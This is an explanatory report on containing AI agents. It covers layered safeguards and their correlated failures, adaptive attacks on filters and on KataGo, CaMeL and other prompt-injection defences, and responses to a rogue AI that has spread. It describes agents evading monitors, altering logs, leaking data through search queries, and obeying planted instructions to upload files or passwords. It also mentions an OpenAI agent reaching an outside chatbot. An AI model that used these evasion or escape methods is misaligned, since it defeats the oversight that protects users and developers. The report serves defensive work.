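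One of the seven safeguards, a classifier, cut the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six had no measurable effect on their own. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got past the classifier 19% of the time. The number of safeguards would therefore have been a very misleading guide to their combined strength.

Testing the layers separately was also misleading. Where the comparisons were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the whole stack than the separate results predicted. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, compared with a predicted 60%. The model was old and weak, so these rates are a poor guide to current products, but the case for testing the whole stack does not depend on them.

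*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues that the rule for approving an action should depend on which monitors can be fooled together, as well as how many there are. Suppose two monitors use the same AI model and a third uses fixed rules. If any two can approve an action, an attacker needs only one trick that fools the model. Requiring approval from the fixed rules and at least one other monitor would force the attacker to beat two different mechanisms.

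### Making the attacker start again

Defenders can recover much of the benefit of layers by hiding which one stopped an attempt. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and running every request through every layer, even after one has flagged it, so that response times don't reveal which layer did. Running every layer takes more computing power. It would, for example, cancel the saving in Anthropic's most efficient filter design, which sends few requests to its larger classifier.

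Hiding which layer blocked a request doesn't help if the attacker can practise on a good copy of the defences, so McKenzie and colleagues also advise companies to keep their safeguard models private and make them different from public ones. Hiding the layer also doesn't stop every search for a working attack, since AISI's automated attack needed to know only whether a request had been blocked.

The defender can erase the agent's progress by restoring the sandbox and wiping the agent's memory after each failed attempt. The agent then has to beat all three layers in a single attempt, and the average number of attempts needed returns to 1,000. This reset has to cover everything the agent can write to, including shared services. Resetting does nothing against a human attacker, who remembers what worked. Changing a layer can have a similar effect to a reset, because an attacker that has found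 a way past the old version must start again on that layer.

A strict limit on attempts works even if the agent keeps its progress. With three attempts in total, its chance of getting past the three layers is still under 1%. But honest agents trigger defences too. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary actions, an honest agent that takes 100 actions has about a 57% chance of at least three blocks. If each wrongly blocks 0.05%, about the rate of Anthropic's best filter on ordinary traffic, the chance falls to around one in 2,000. Accurate layers therefore let a defender set a much stricter limit. The limit has to apply to all the agents that can communicate, as the message board showed.

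The last part is responding to alarms. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that made one attempt every ten seconds would have about 90 attempts in the first 15 minutes and about 1,000 by the end. Its chance of breaching three independent layers would rise from 9% to 63% over that time. An agent that kept its progress between attempts would almost certainly get through before the first alarm, so defending against a fast attacker calls for an automatic pause rather than a faster reviewer.

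Alarms can also share a cause of failure. If an automatic monitor, a human reviewer and a later investigation all read the same log, an agent that alters the log can defeat all three. Rein recommends treating the systems that record and display an agent's behaviour as critical to security, and everything the agent writes as untrusted.

Defenders also need to check that each layer still works, because when several layers protect the same thing, one can fail without any visible harm. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's safety disclosures, Anthropic found that it had overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers for 11 months. In the three-layer example, losing one layer raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and nobody would notice until an attack succeeded or somebody tested that layer alone.

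### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several arguments as a kind of defence in depth. In its discussion of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, the report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe hidden misalignment in all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes would limit the damage. Anthropic considers these safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned only in some situations, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is hidden and pervasive.

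These arguments are not independent. A model with stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes could also be better at hiding misalignment in tests and avoiding the monitors. If the claim about capabilities is wrong, the other two become less reliable, so a reader cannot multiply the chances that each is wrong to get the chance that all three are.

In METR's review of this part of the report, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident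 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers judged one company's evidence without testing its defences, so the safeguards may be better than they could establish.

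An agent's limited capability is an unusual layer of defence because defenders lose it as models improve. It also affects how well every other layer works. Even if the other layers remain independent, a modest loss at each one greatly weakens the combined defence. If a more capable agent gets past each of three layers 20% of the time instead of 10%, its chance of getting past all three rises from 1 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000. At 30%, the chance is 27 in 1,000.

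Anthropic had already raised its own estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different risk, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR had much more access to the company's data for this review. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

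## Can a specialised or weaker system beat a more general one?

As general agents improve, containing them depends less on their own limits and more on whether a defence can beat an agent that is more capable overall. In games, specialised programs routinely beat more generally capable opponents, and programs that are weaker by almost any ordinary measure sometimes do too.

### Chess engines and language models

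The strongest chess players are engines, programs that can only play chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, from a list that ranks engines against one another. General language models are far behind. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives estimated ratings on the scale of Lichess, an online chess site where the median grandmaster has 2730. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. QUEEN, a small model the researchers built for chess, reached 2697 with about a thousandth as many weights. Under the usual rating formula, QUEEN should take about 95% of the points against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

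QUEEN combines a small language model with part of a chess engine so that it can explain its moves. It first learned from sample explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, then improved over seven rounds by analysing the positions after its best candidate moves and learning from the results. It ended up about 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, so a specialist can overtake the general model that helped to train it.

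Newer general models have not closed the gap. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard with models released up to November 2026, gives the best of them, a version of Gemini 4, a rating of 2243. That estimate comes from 13 games and could be off by 200 points either way. GPT-6 Astra is at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. An engine rated only 2357, which the site uses to calibrate its scale, has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other.

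General ability is a poor guide to chess strength, even among general models. On the leaderboard, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, has a rating of 1643, while GPT-5.5, from April 2026, rates no higher than 523 on any setting. A program that plays random moves has a rating of 400.

As in noughts and crosses, a chess engine's advantage covers only moves on the board. An agent can get past the engine without being good at chess if it can switch the engine off or relay moves from a stronger one. *CheatBench* (2026) includes a test of whether an agent plays fairly or cheats when it has to beat Stockfish or the Go program KataGo from a favourable position.

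A defender who uses specialised defences to guard separate routes has to worry about the weakest one. Suppose a sandbox has five ways out. Four have defences that each fail 1% of the time, and the fifth has one that fails 30% of the time. The average failure rate is 6.8%, but an agent that knows which defence is weakest will take the fifth route and escape 30% of the time, even if the other four defences improve.

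A general agent can also build specialists, but so far not very good ones at short notice. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave general models an hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Programs by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people. Those people had much longer than an hour, so the result mostly shows that good specialists take time to build, and a defender can build them before the agent starts work.

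### The programs that beat KataGo

A strong specialist can also lose in its own domain to an opponent that has found a flaw in it. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but it could not look inside the network.

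The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo's look-ahead search was turned off, by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from ending a game while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired KataGo, and it exploited a different flaw: KataGo misjudges whether certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones are safe. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 96% of its games against the repaired version and 97% against the original, with both versions using enough search to be stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only a little. When it examined ten million positions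 per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

This adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs can beat the adversary, so it is not a better Go player in general. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, so that estimate would not have given useful warning of the attack.

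KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring-shaped positions. In one test after this change, the adversary won none of 50 games. After further training, the adversary used a variant of the same attack to win 47% of games against the same network, even though the network was using much more search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developers' continued training of KataGo on positions from known attacks. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

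| Defence | Positions examined per move by the defended program | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

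The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games in the third row won 4% when the defended program examined 4,096 positions per move. The 42% in the fourth row is the win rate of a different adversary, which had much more training. But no defence held against every new adversary, and most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring.

Over the nine rounds, finding each new attack took far more computation than learning to stop it, about 18 times as much in total. A defender who could find enough attacks might eventually run out of new ones, but after nine rounds the adversary that moved last still won, as in the adaptive tests of filters.

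Go should favour the defender because the rules never change, a player has at most a few hundred legal moves, and the loser is clear. Tseng and colleagues infer that robustness will be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings, and it is hard to see why a trained filter or monitor would be easier to secure than KataGo.

The same experiments are somewhat encouraging for weaker defenders, because a general agent may have flaws like KataGo's. The agent's developer can look for them as Wang and colleagues did, by practising against a frozen copy as often as it likes. But KataGo could not learn during a game or decide to play something else, and a general agent may be able to do both. A defence that depends on a flaw in the agent might work only until the agent notices or the next version comes out.

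### How much a capability gap matters between language models

Go shows that a weaker attacker can win, but not how often this happens. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this for jailbreaks in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. One language model (the attacker) wrote messages meant to get another (the target) to answer a harmful request. The study covered more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets and four published attack methods. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training, because a model that refused to attack would look weak even if it were capable. Each attacker worked on 50 harmful requests, usually with up to 25 attempts at each.

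Scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, served as the measure of capability. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was more capable and less often when the target was. For a given target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the attacker's score and the target's.

To calculate the gap, the researchers converted each exam score *s* to its log-odds, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and subtracted the target's figure from the attacker's. They then fitted a straight line to the log-odds of success. With the median values across targets, the line is

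log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If the attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the attack succeeds on about 31% of requests. The formula gives about 68% if the attacker scores 80% and the target 62%, and about 9% if those scores are reversed.

An advantage in general ability matters a great deal here, but it does not guarantee a win. The usual worry in containment is a capable agent facing a simpler guard, which corresponds to the 68% case. The 9% case also matters if a single success is enough.

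Four weak targets, all early models in Meta's Llama series, also resisted far more capable attackers much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training explains this, though some of these models were known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The exception is probably the most useful finding for defenders, since it suggests that work on defence can make up for a large gap in ability, though it makes the model somewhat less useful.

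An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its exam scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in science and engineering. The researchers suggest that persuasion may partly explain this, but the correlation cannot establish that.

The curve describes attacks roughly like those a clever person would make by arguing, pretending or rephrasing. It does not cover mechanical searches, which can succeed without understanding the target. AISI's automated search, for example, beat Anthropic's filters although it was far less generally capable than the model behind them. The study tested whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, and a monitor that watches an agent's actions might behave differently.

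Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will find it harder to break models as the models become more capable than the testers. But a more capable AI may still break a system that people failed to break, so a weaker tester's failure will provide less and less evidence that a system is secure.

### Specialised AI against an AI that has already spread

All of these contests take place within set limits. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the RAND report about Alice and Bob, has also considered what could be done after an AI escapes and copies itself across the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) covers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatens human survival or the continuity of government.

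Two of the three measures are very blunt. One is to damage electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The other is to shut down the internet, which would slow the AI's spread but leave existing copies running. The third measure is tool AI, which Vermeer divides into two kinds.

*Digital vermin* would be self-copying programs that spread through the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the processing power it needs. They would not have to find the AI or understand it. Vermeer compares them to a pest that someone releases into an ecosystem. They would need three properties:

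- the hacking ability to get into new systems and stay there
- the ability to modify themselves, so that they can settle in unfamiliar systems and compete with the AI for resources
- ideally, a kill switch, so that people can get rid of them afterwards

A kill switch for the vermin is optional because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without one, people could defeat the AI and still be left with the vermin.

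*Hunter/killer AI* would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need the same hacking ability, enough skill to defeat an opponent that adapts, and some assurance that it stays under human control or shares human aims. Vermeer suspects nobody can have both that skill and that assurance. A hunter that must ask permission or use only approved methods may be too slow and predictable to catch an AI without such limits, but one with the same freedom as the rogue AI might go rogue itself.

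Speed matters because the hunter has to remove copies faster than the rogue AI makes them. Suppose each copy takes over two more computers a day, and the hunter then clears a fixed share of all the infected ones. If it clears 60% a day, 1,000 copies grow to about 6,200 in ten days. If it clears 70%, they shrink to about 350. A few restrictions on the hunter could be enough to cut its clearance rate from 70% to 60%, which would let the rogue AI keep spreading.

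The hunter may have a large advantage in computing power. The rogue AI would have to steal processing time from scattered machines whose owners are trying to keep it out, while governments and companies could give the hunter whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this advantage might outweigh the restrictions, provided that more computing power makes an AI more capable. The advantage would be smaller if the rogue AI had taken over a data centre.

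He considers tool AI more likely to work than the other two measures, but calls it highly speculative, and he concludes that existing tools probably offer no reliable answer to an AI that has spread worldwide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants said that current capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. These opinions are weak evidence about how a real case would go, because they were formed in role-playing exercises whose designers had decided how far the agents spread.

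Vermeer's proposals start with narrow tools, but the properties he lists are broad. A program that can break into unfamiliar systems, rewrite itself and outwit an adaptable opponent has many of the abilities of a general agent. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible, though not certain, that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent one. If so, the two might be able to take over by working together.

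### Finding flaws before an attacker does

Defenders can avoid some of this danger by using a capable AI to find flaws before the contest starts, so that engineers can repair them. The repaired program is still a narrow defence with no goals of its own, and the repairs remain after the AI is switched off.

Trail of Bits and OpenAI are doing this for more than 30 open-source projects in a programme called Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes one test on zlib, a compression library that many other programs use. Experts had reviewed zlib so thoroughly that reading its code again was unlikely to turn up much. The model concluded this on its own and chose to fuzz the library instead. In a day it built tests for a dozen of the library's entry points, which would have taken a skilled researcher weeks, and found several flaws that existing automatic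 tests had missed.

The model also discarded weak results, including an early crash that it classified as one real programs would almost never trigger. This filtering helps the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, because a flood of trivial reports could keep them from fixing serious flaws. Trail of Bits was still disclosing the zlib flaws privately when it described the test, so outsiders could not yet judge how serious they were. Anthropic's Project Glasswing also uses AI to find flaws so that defenders can fix them first.

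Attackers can use the same kind of model as defenders, and a defender who finds most of the flaws may still miss one that an attacker finds. Suppose a software library has ten serious flaws, and the defender and the attacker each have an independent 80% chance of finding each one. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed is 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.8)¹⁰, or about 83%.

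Assuming that the attacker and defender find flaws independently is pessimistic in this case. If both sides use the same model in much the same way, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender will already have fixed most of what the attacker finds. Similar blind spots, which weaken a stack of AI monitors, therefore help the defender here. The threat to the defender is an attacker who has a better model or uses the same model for longer.

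AI companies can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before its general release. This protects other software, but it does less for the sandbox where the company first runs the model, because only older models have searched that sandbox for flaws. The company could ask the new model to search the sandbox too, but it would have to run the model somewhere during the search and trust the model to report every flaw it found.

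## How much usefulness must be given up for a defence to hold?

An agent with no network connection, no passwords and no memory of earlier sessions is much easier to contain than one with all three. It can still summarise a report or check a proof that somebody gives it, but it can't look up a price, send an email or continue yesterday's work, which are the sorts of things people want agents for. Each permission that restores some of these abilities also restores part of the attack surface. Network access gives the agent a way to send data out, a password lets it act in somebody's name, and lasting memory can carry a harmful instruction from one session into the next.

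Permissions can also be riskier together than apart. An agent that can both read private files and contact others could leak those files, but with only one of these permissions it would have little or no way to do so.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks and each failure costs $1,000, so the average loss is 10 cents a task. If a later version fails once in 100,000 tasks but has enough access that each failure costs $1 million, the average loss is $10 a task, a hundred times as much.

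Attackers who got one try at Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but those who could adapt over 100 tries succeeded 5–6% of the time. Anthropic therefore concentrates on limiting what Claude can access rather than relying on training alone.

The claude.ai chatbot runs Claude's code in a gVisor sandbox on Anthropic's servers and discards the files after each session. Claude can't touch the user's computer, so it can do little harm or useful work there. Claude Code, a programming tool, runs on the user's own machine. At first it had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which Claude can change files in the project folder without asking but has no network access by default. This cut permission requests by 84%. Isolation did not reduce usefulness in this case, because users no longer had to check actions that the sandbox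 had made fairly harmless.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may be unable to judge whether a command is safe. It runs commands in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user chooses, and passwords stay outside. The first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any fault at start-up left the user with nothing that worked. Anthropic then moved the program that directs the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal.

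Most of the failures that Anthropic admits were in software it had written itself, while the established sandboxes held. Claude Code acted on settings in a project folder before the user had said whether to trust it. Cowork's network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's service, which the product needs. Hidden instructions in a file got Claude to upload the user's other files to an outsider's account on that service. The filter had checked only the destination, but it now also checks that each request belongs to the user's session.

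In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a task that included sending out passwords. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that checks for conflicts with the user's wishes had no conflict to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking outgoing traffic or keeping the passwords out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak.

Strong isolation can also weaken other defences. The virtual machine that contained Claude in Cowork also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

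### Approval fatigue

Instead of removing an agent's permissions, a developer can ask a person to approve each risky action. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests. It also reports that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, since most requests are presumably harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who reviews 100 a day will see a harmful one about every ten days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

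Anthropic now offers a classifier that approves commands in the user's place. It blocks only 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends using the classifier inside a sandbox, as one of several layers.

Even an attentive person asked to approve an agent's action may not see what is wrong with it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can make a harmful command look innocuous or hide data in an ordinary email. Approval is more useful when requests are rare and concern something the person can judge, such as the price of a flight.

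### A plan that outside text cannot change

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets an agent keep its tools but controls how the agent combines them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

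1. A planning model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a second model, which finds the address but has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model. It attaches a label that, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, records where the address came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the address inherits the label.
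4. Before each tool runs, a rule checks the labels and allows or denies the action. For example, a rule might allow emails only to trusted addresses and ask the user about any others.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. But the email could give a false address for Bob. The program would then run as planned and send the reminder to the attacker, unless the rule in step 4 stopped it.

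### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a test covering office work, banking, chat and travel, while an undefended agent completed 84%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to an ordinary agent's. Most later tests found a larger loss of usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams in which a lead agent delegates work to others. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

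| Model | Industrial tasks, undefended | Industrial tasks, CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, undefended | AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 (AgentDojo figures exclude tasks it refused) | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |

Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look somewhere else, but CaMeL can only follow the branches already in its program. The loss of usefulness may therefore shrink as models get better at planning ahead. The newer models did lose less on the AgentDojo tasks, although Fable 5 lost 21 percentage points on the industrial ones.

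These tests left out the rules in step 4, which can reduce usefulness much more than the fixed plan does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with the rules off and 37.5% with them on. Some tasks require what a strict rule forbids, such as paying a bill whose details come from an untrusted file. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59, though some attacks succeeded against it.

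Results also depend heavily on how well the defence suits the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints figures from the original study, in which CaMeL completed 1.4% of travel tasks with one model and 74.3% with another. A researcher who reruns a rival's system with a poorly suited model may therefore make it look worse than it is.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the plan needs a branch for every screen that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude agent had completed. With CaMeL, the agent completed 28% of them at the first attempt and 57% when the best of five attempts counted. An attacker who controlled part of the screen could still make the agent take the wrong branch of its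 plan.

Two newer designs lose less usefulness. In one, by Garby and colleagues, the agent tests and corrects its program in an artificial environment before running it on real data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with its rules always on, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. But part of the gain came from letting the planning model declare in advance that certain untrusted data was acceptable, and both successful attacks used that exception.

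Odersky and colleagues have agents write programs in a language whose compiler rejects any program that could leak data marked as secret. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 under attack on 12 of their own tasks. It gave correct answers 99% of the time with this protection and 83% without it. The defence made the agent more useful in this test, but 12 tasks are too few to show how often that would happen.

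Giving up usefulness does not guarantee security. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a different defence, which limits an agent's privileges. The defence cut the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of four models, without clearly reducing successful attacks. The test used a version adapted for command-line agents, so the original may do better.

### What CaMeL leaves open

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps: CaMeL treats the user's first request as trusted, an attacker may still manipulate the agent's output, and side channels may leak data. The first gap matters in cases like Anthropic's exercise, where the harmful instruction came from an employee. Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap in the messages agents send each other. An agent that treats a web page as untrusted data may still copy part of it into a message, which the next agent reads as a trusted instruction. Separating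 instructions from data in those messages stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded.

CaMeL also assumes that the planning model is on the user's side. If that model has aims of its own, it can write a harmful plan, and the interpreter will protect the plan from interference. The rules in step 4 are the part of CaMeL that would still help to contain a hostile agent, because they check every action regardless of who planned it, but they also made CaMeL fail so many banking tasks. The language used by Odersky and colleagues is closer to what containment needs, because its threat model treats the agent's own model as a possible attacker.

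### An agent that books travel

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes a simulated travel agent with 25 tools for searching, booking, paying and sending messages, on a platform that stores trip histories and payment methods. A developer could offer a useful service with far fewer tools. The table gives three possible levels.

| Permissions | What the agent can do | Harm that remains possible |
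|---|---|---|
| Search approved travel sites, with no personal data, payment or memory | Compare flights and hotels and suggest a shortlist | Recommend a poor hotel because of text planted in its description |
| Also see when the traveller is free, and fill in bookings for a person to approve | Prepare a whole trip, ready for payment | Put private details in a booking form, or prepare a wrong booking that a hurried person approves |
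| Also pay, change and cancel bookings, send email and remember earlier trips | Replace a cancelled flight at 3 a.m. while the traveller sleeps | Waste money, cancel trips, email private details to strangers, or follow a planted instruction on later trips |

Even the first level leaves the agent a way to leak data. If a search can name any of 1,000 cities and 365 dates, it can carry about 18 bits, so 14 searches could carry a 256-bit encryption key to somebody who reads the travel site's records. The developer can't close that channel without ending the searches. Least privilege still works here because the agent has no key to send and knows little more than where and when somebody wants to travel.

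At the second level, the developer can reduce the risk with almost no loss of usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing a booking agent only the free times in a calendar, not the event descriptions, where other people could plant instructions. A fixed plan also suits this level. A dishonest hotel description might still win the hotel a high rating, but it couldn't add a step that sends the traveller's data elsewhere.

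The third level needs limits that the agent can't change. For example, a bank could issue a card that works only with airlines and hotels, up to $1,500 a trip. The bank can enforce this without knowing why the agent is buying anything. But an agent that can start 200 trips a month could still spend $300,000, so the card needs a monthly limit too. The per-trip limit would also block an $1,800 replacement ticket, even if the traveller urgently needed it, and no spending limit would stop the agent from emailing somebody's passport number.

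For an ordinary trip, the second level provides most of the benefit. A developer could grant the extra permissions only when a flight is cancelled and withdraw them a day later.

### Why developers leave protections off

Defences slow agents down and make them more expensive to run. *Airlock* added 7–11% to the time its agent took, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL processed almost three times as much text for a typical task. Unfinished tasks can be a bigger burden. When CaMeL's rules reduced its completion rate on banking tasks from 66.7% to 37.5%, people would have had to do another 29 tasks in every 100, which is nearly five hours of work at ten minutes each. Customers notice the delays and unfinished tasks every day, whereas a breach is rare and may hurt somebody else, as when OpenAI's convenient shared library led to a break-in at Hugging Face.

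Tests can also make a defence look unnecessary. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attacks from existing cases worked on an undefended agent, but 17.5% of attacks in newly written cases did. CaMeL cut that rate to 2.5%, but the agent then completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. Many developers would understandably choose the filter, although these fixed cases don't show how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

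Competition adds to the pressure to give agents more access, because a rival that does so can offer to do more work. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026 such access was routine and had made its developers more productive. It argues that not using agents means giving up more as they become more capable, which is true for its competitors as well.

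Liability is also often unclear. When an agent harms an outsider, its developer, the company using it and the person who approved the action may all blame one another. An approval button may give a developer less reason to build a better barrier if it shifts the blame to a user who had little chance of spotting the problem.

Clearer liability would give developers a reason to take other people's losses into account. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes software producers liable for certain harm from defective products without proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe, so that developers pay for the risk they took as well as the harm they caused. As he acknowledges,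 courts usually reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Any form of liability also depends on tracing the harm to its source, and OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Courts also can't collect more than a company has, which limits what liability can do about the largest disasters.

Shared standards would make it harder for one company to gain customers by dropping protections. Anthropic calls for common benchmarks, disclosure of failures and tests across companies. It also points to guidance on AI agents from six government agencies. But the guidance isn't binding, and a common benchmark may soon become a fixed test that every product passes.

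Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for particular applications, because they doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose agent built on current language models. A more ambitious version of this idea is to build AI systems that are very capable in a few fields and deliberately weak in others, in the hope that their success would reduce the pressure to build general ones. Critics reply that persuading the leading companies would not be enough, since many others will eventually be able to build general agents. This is a serious objection to the plan as a way of protecting the world, but it doesn't apply to a company that only needs an agent for a narrow task, such as booking its employees' travel.
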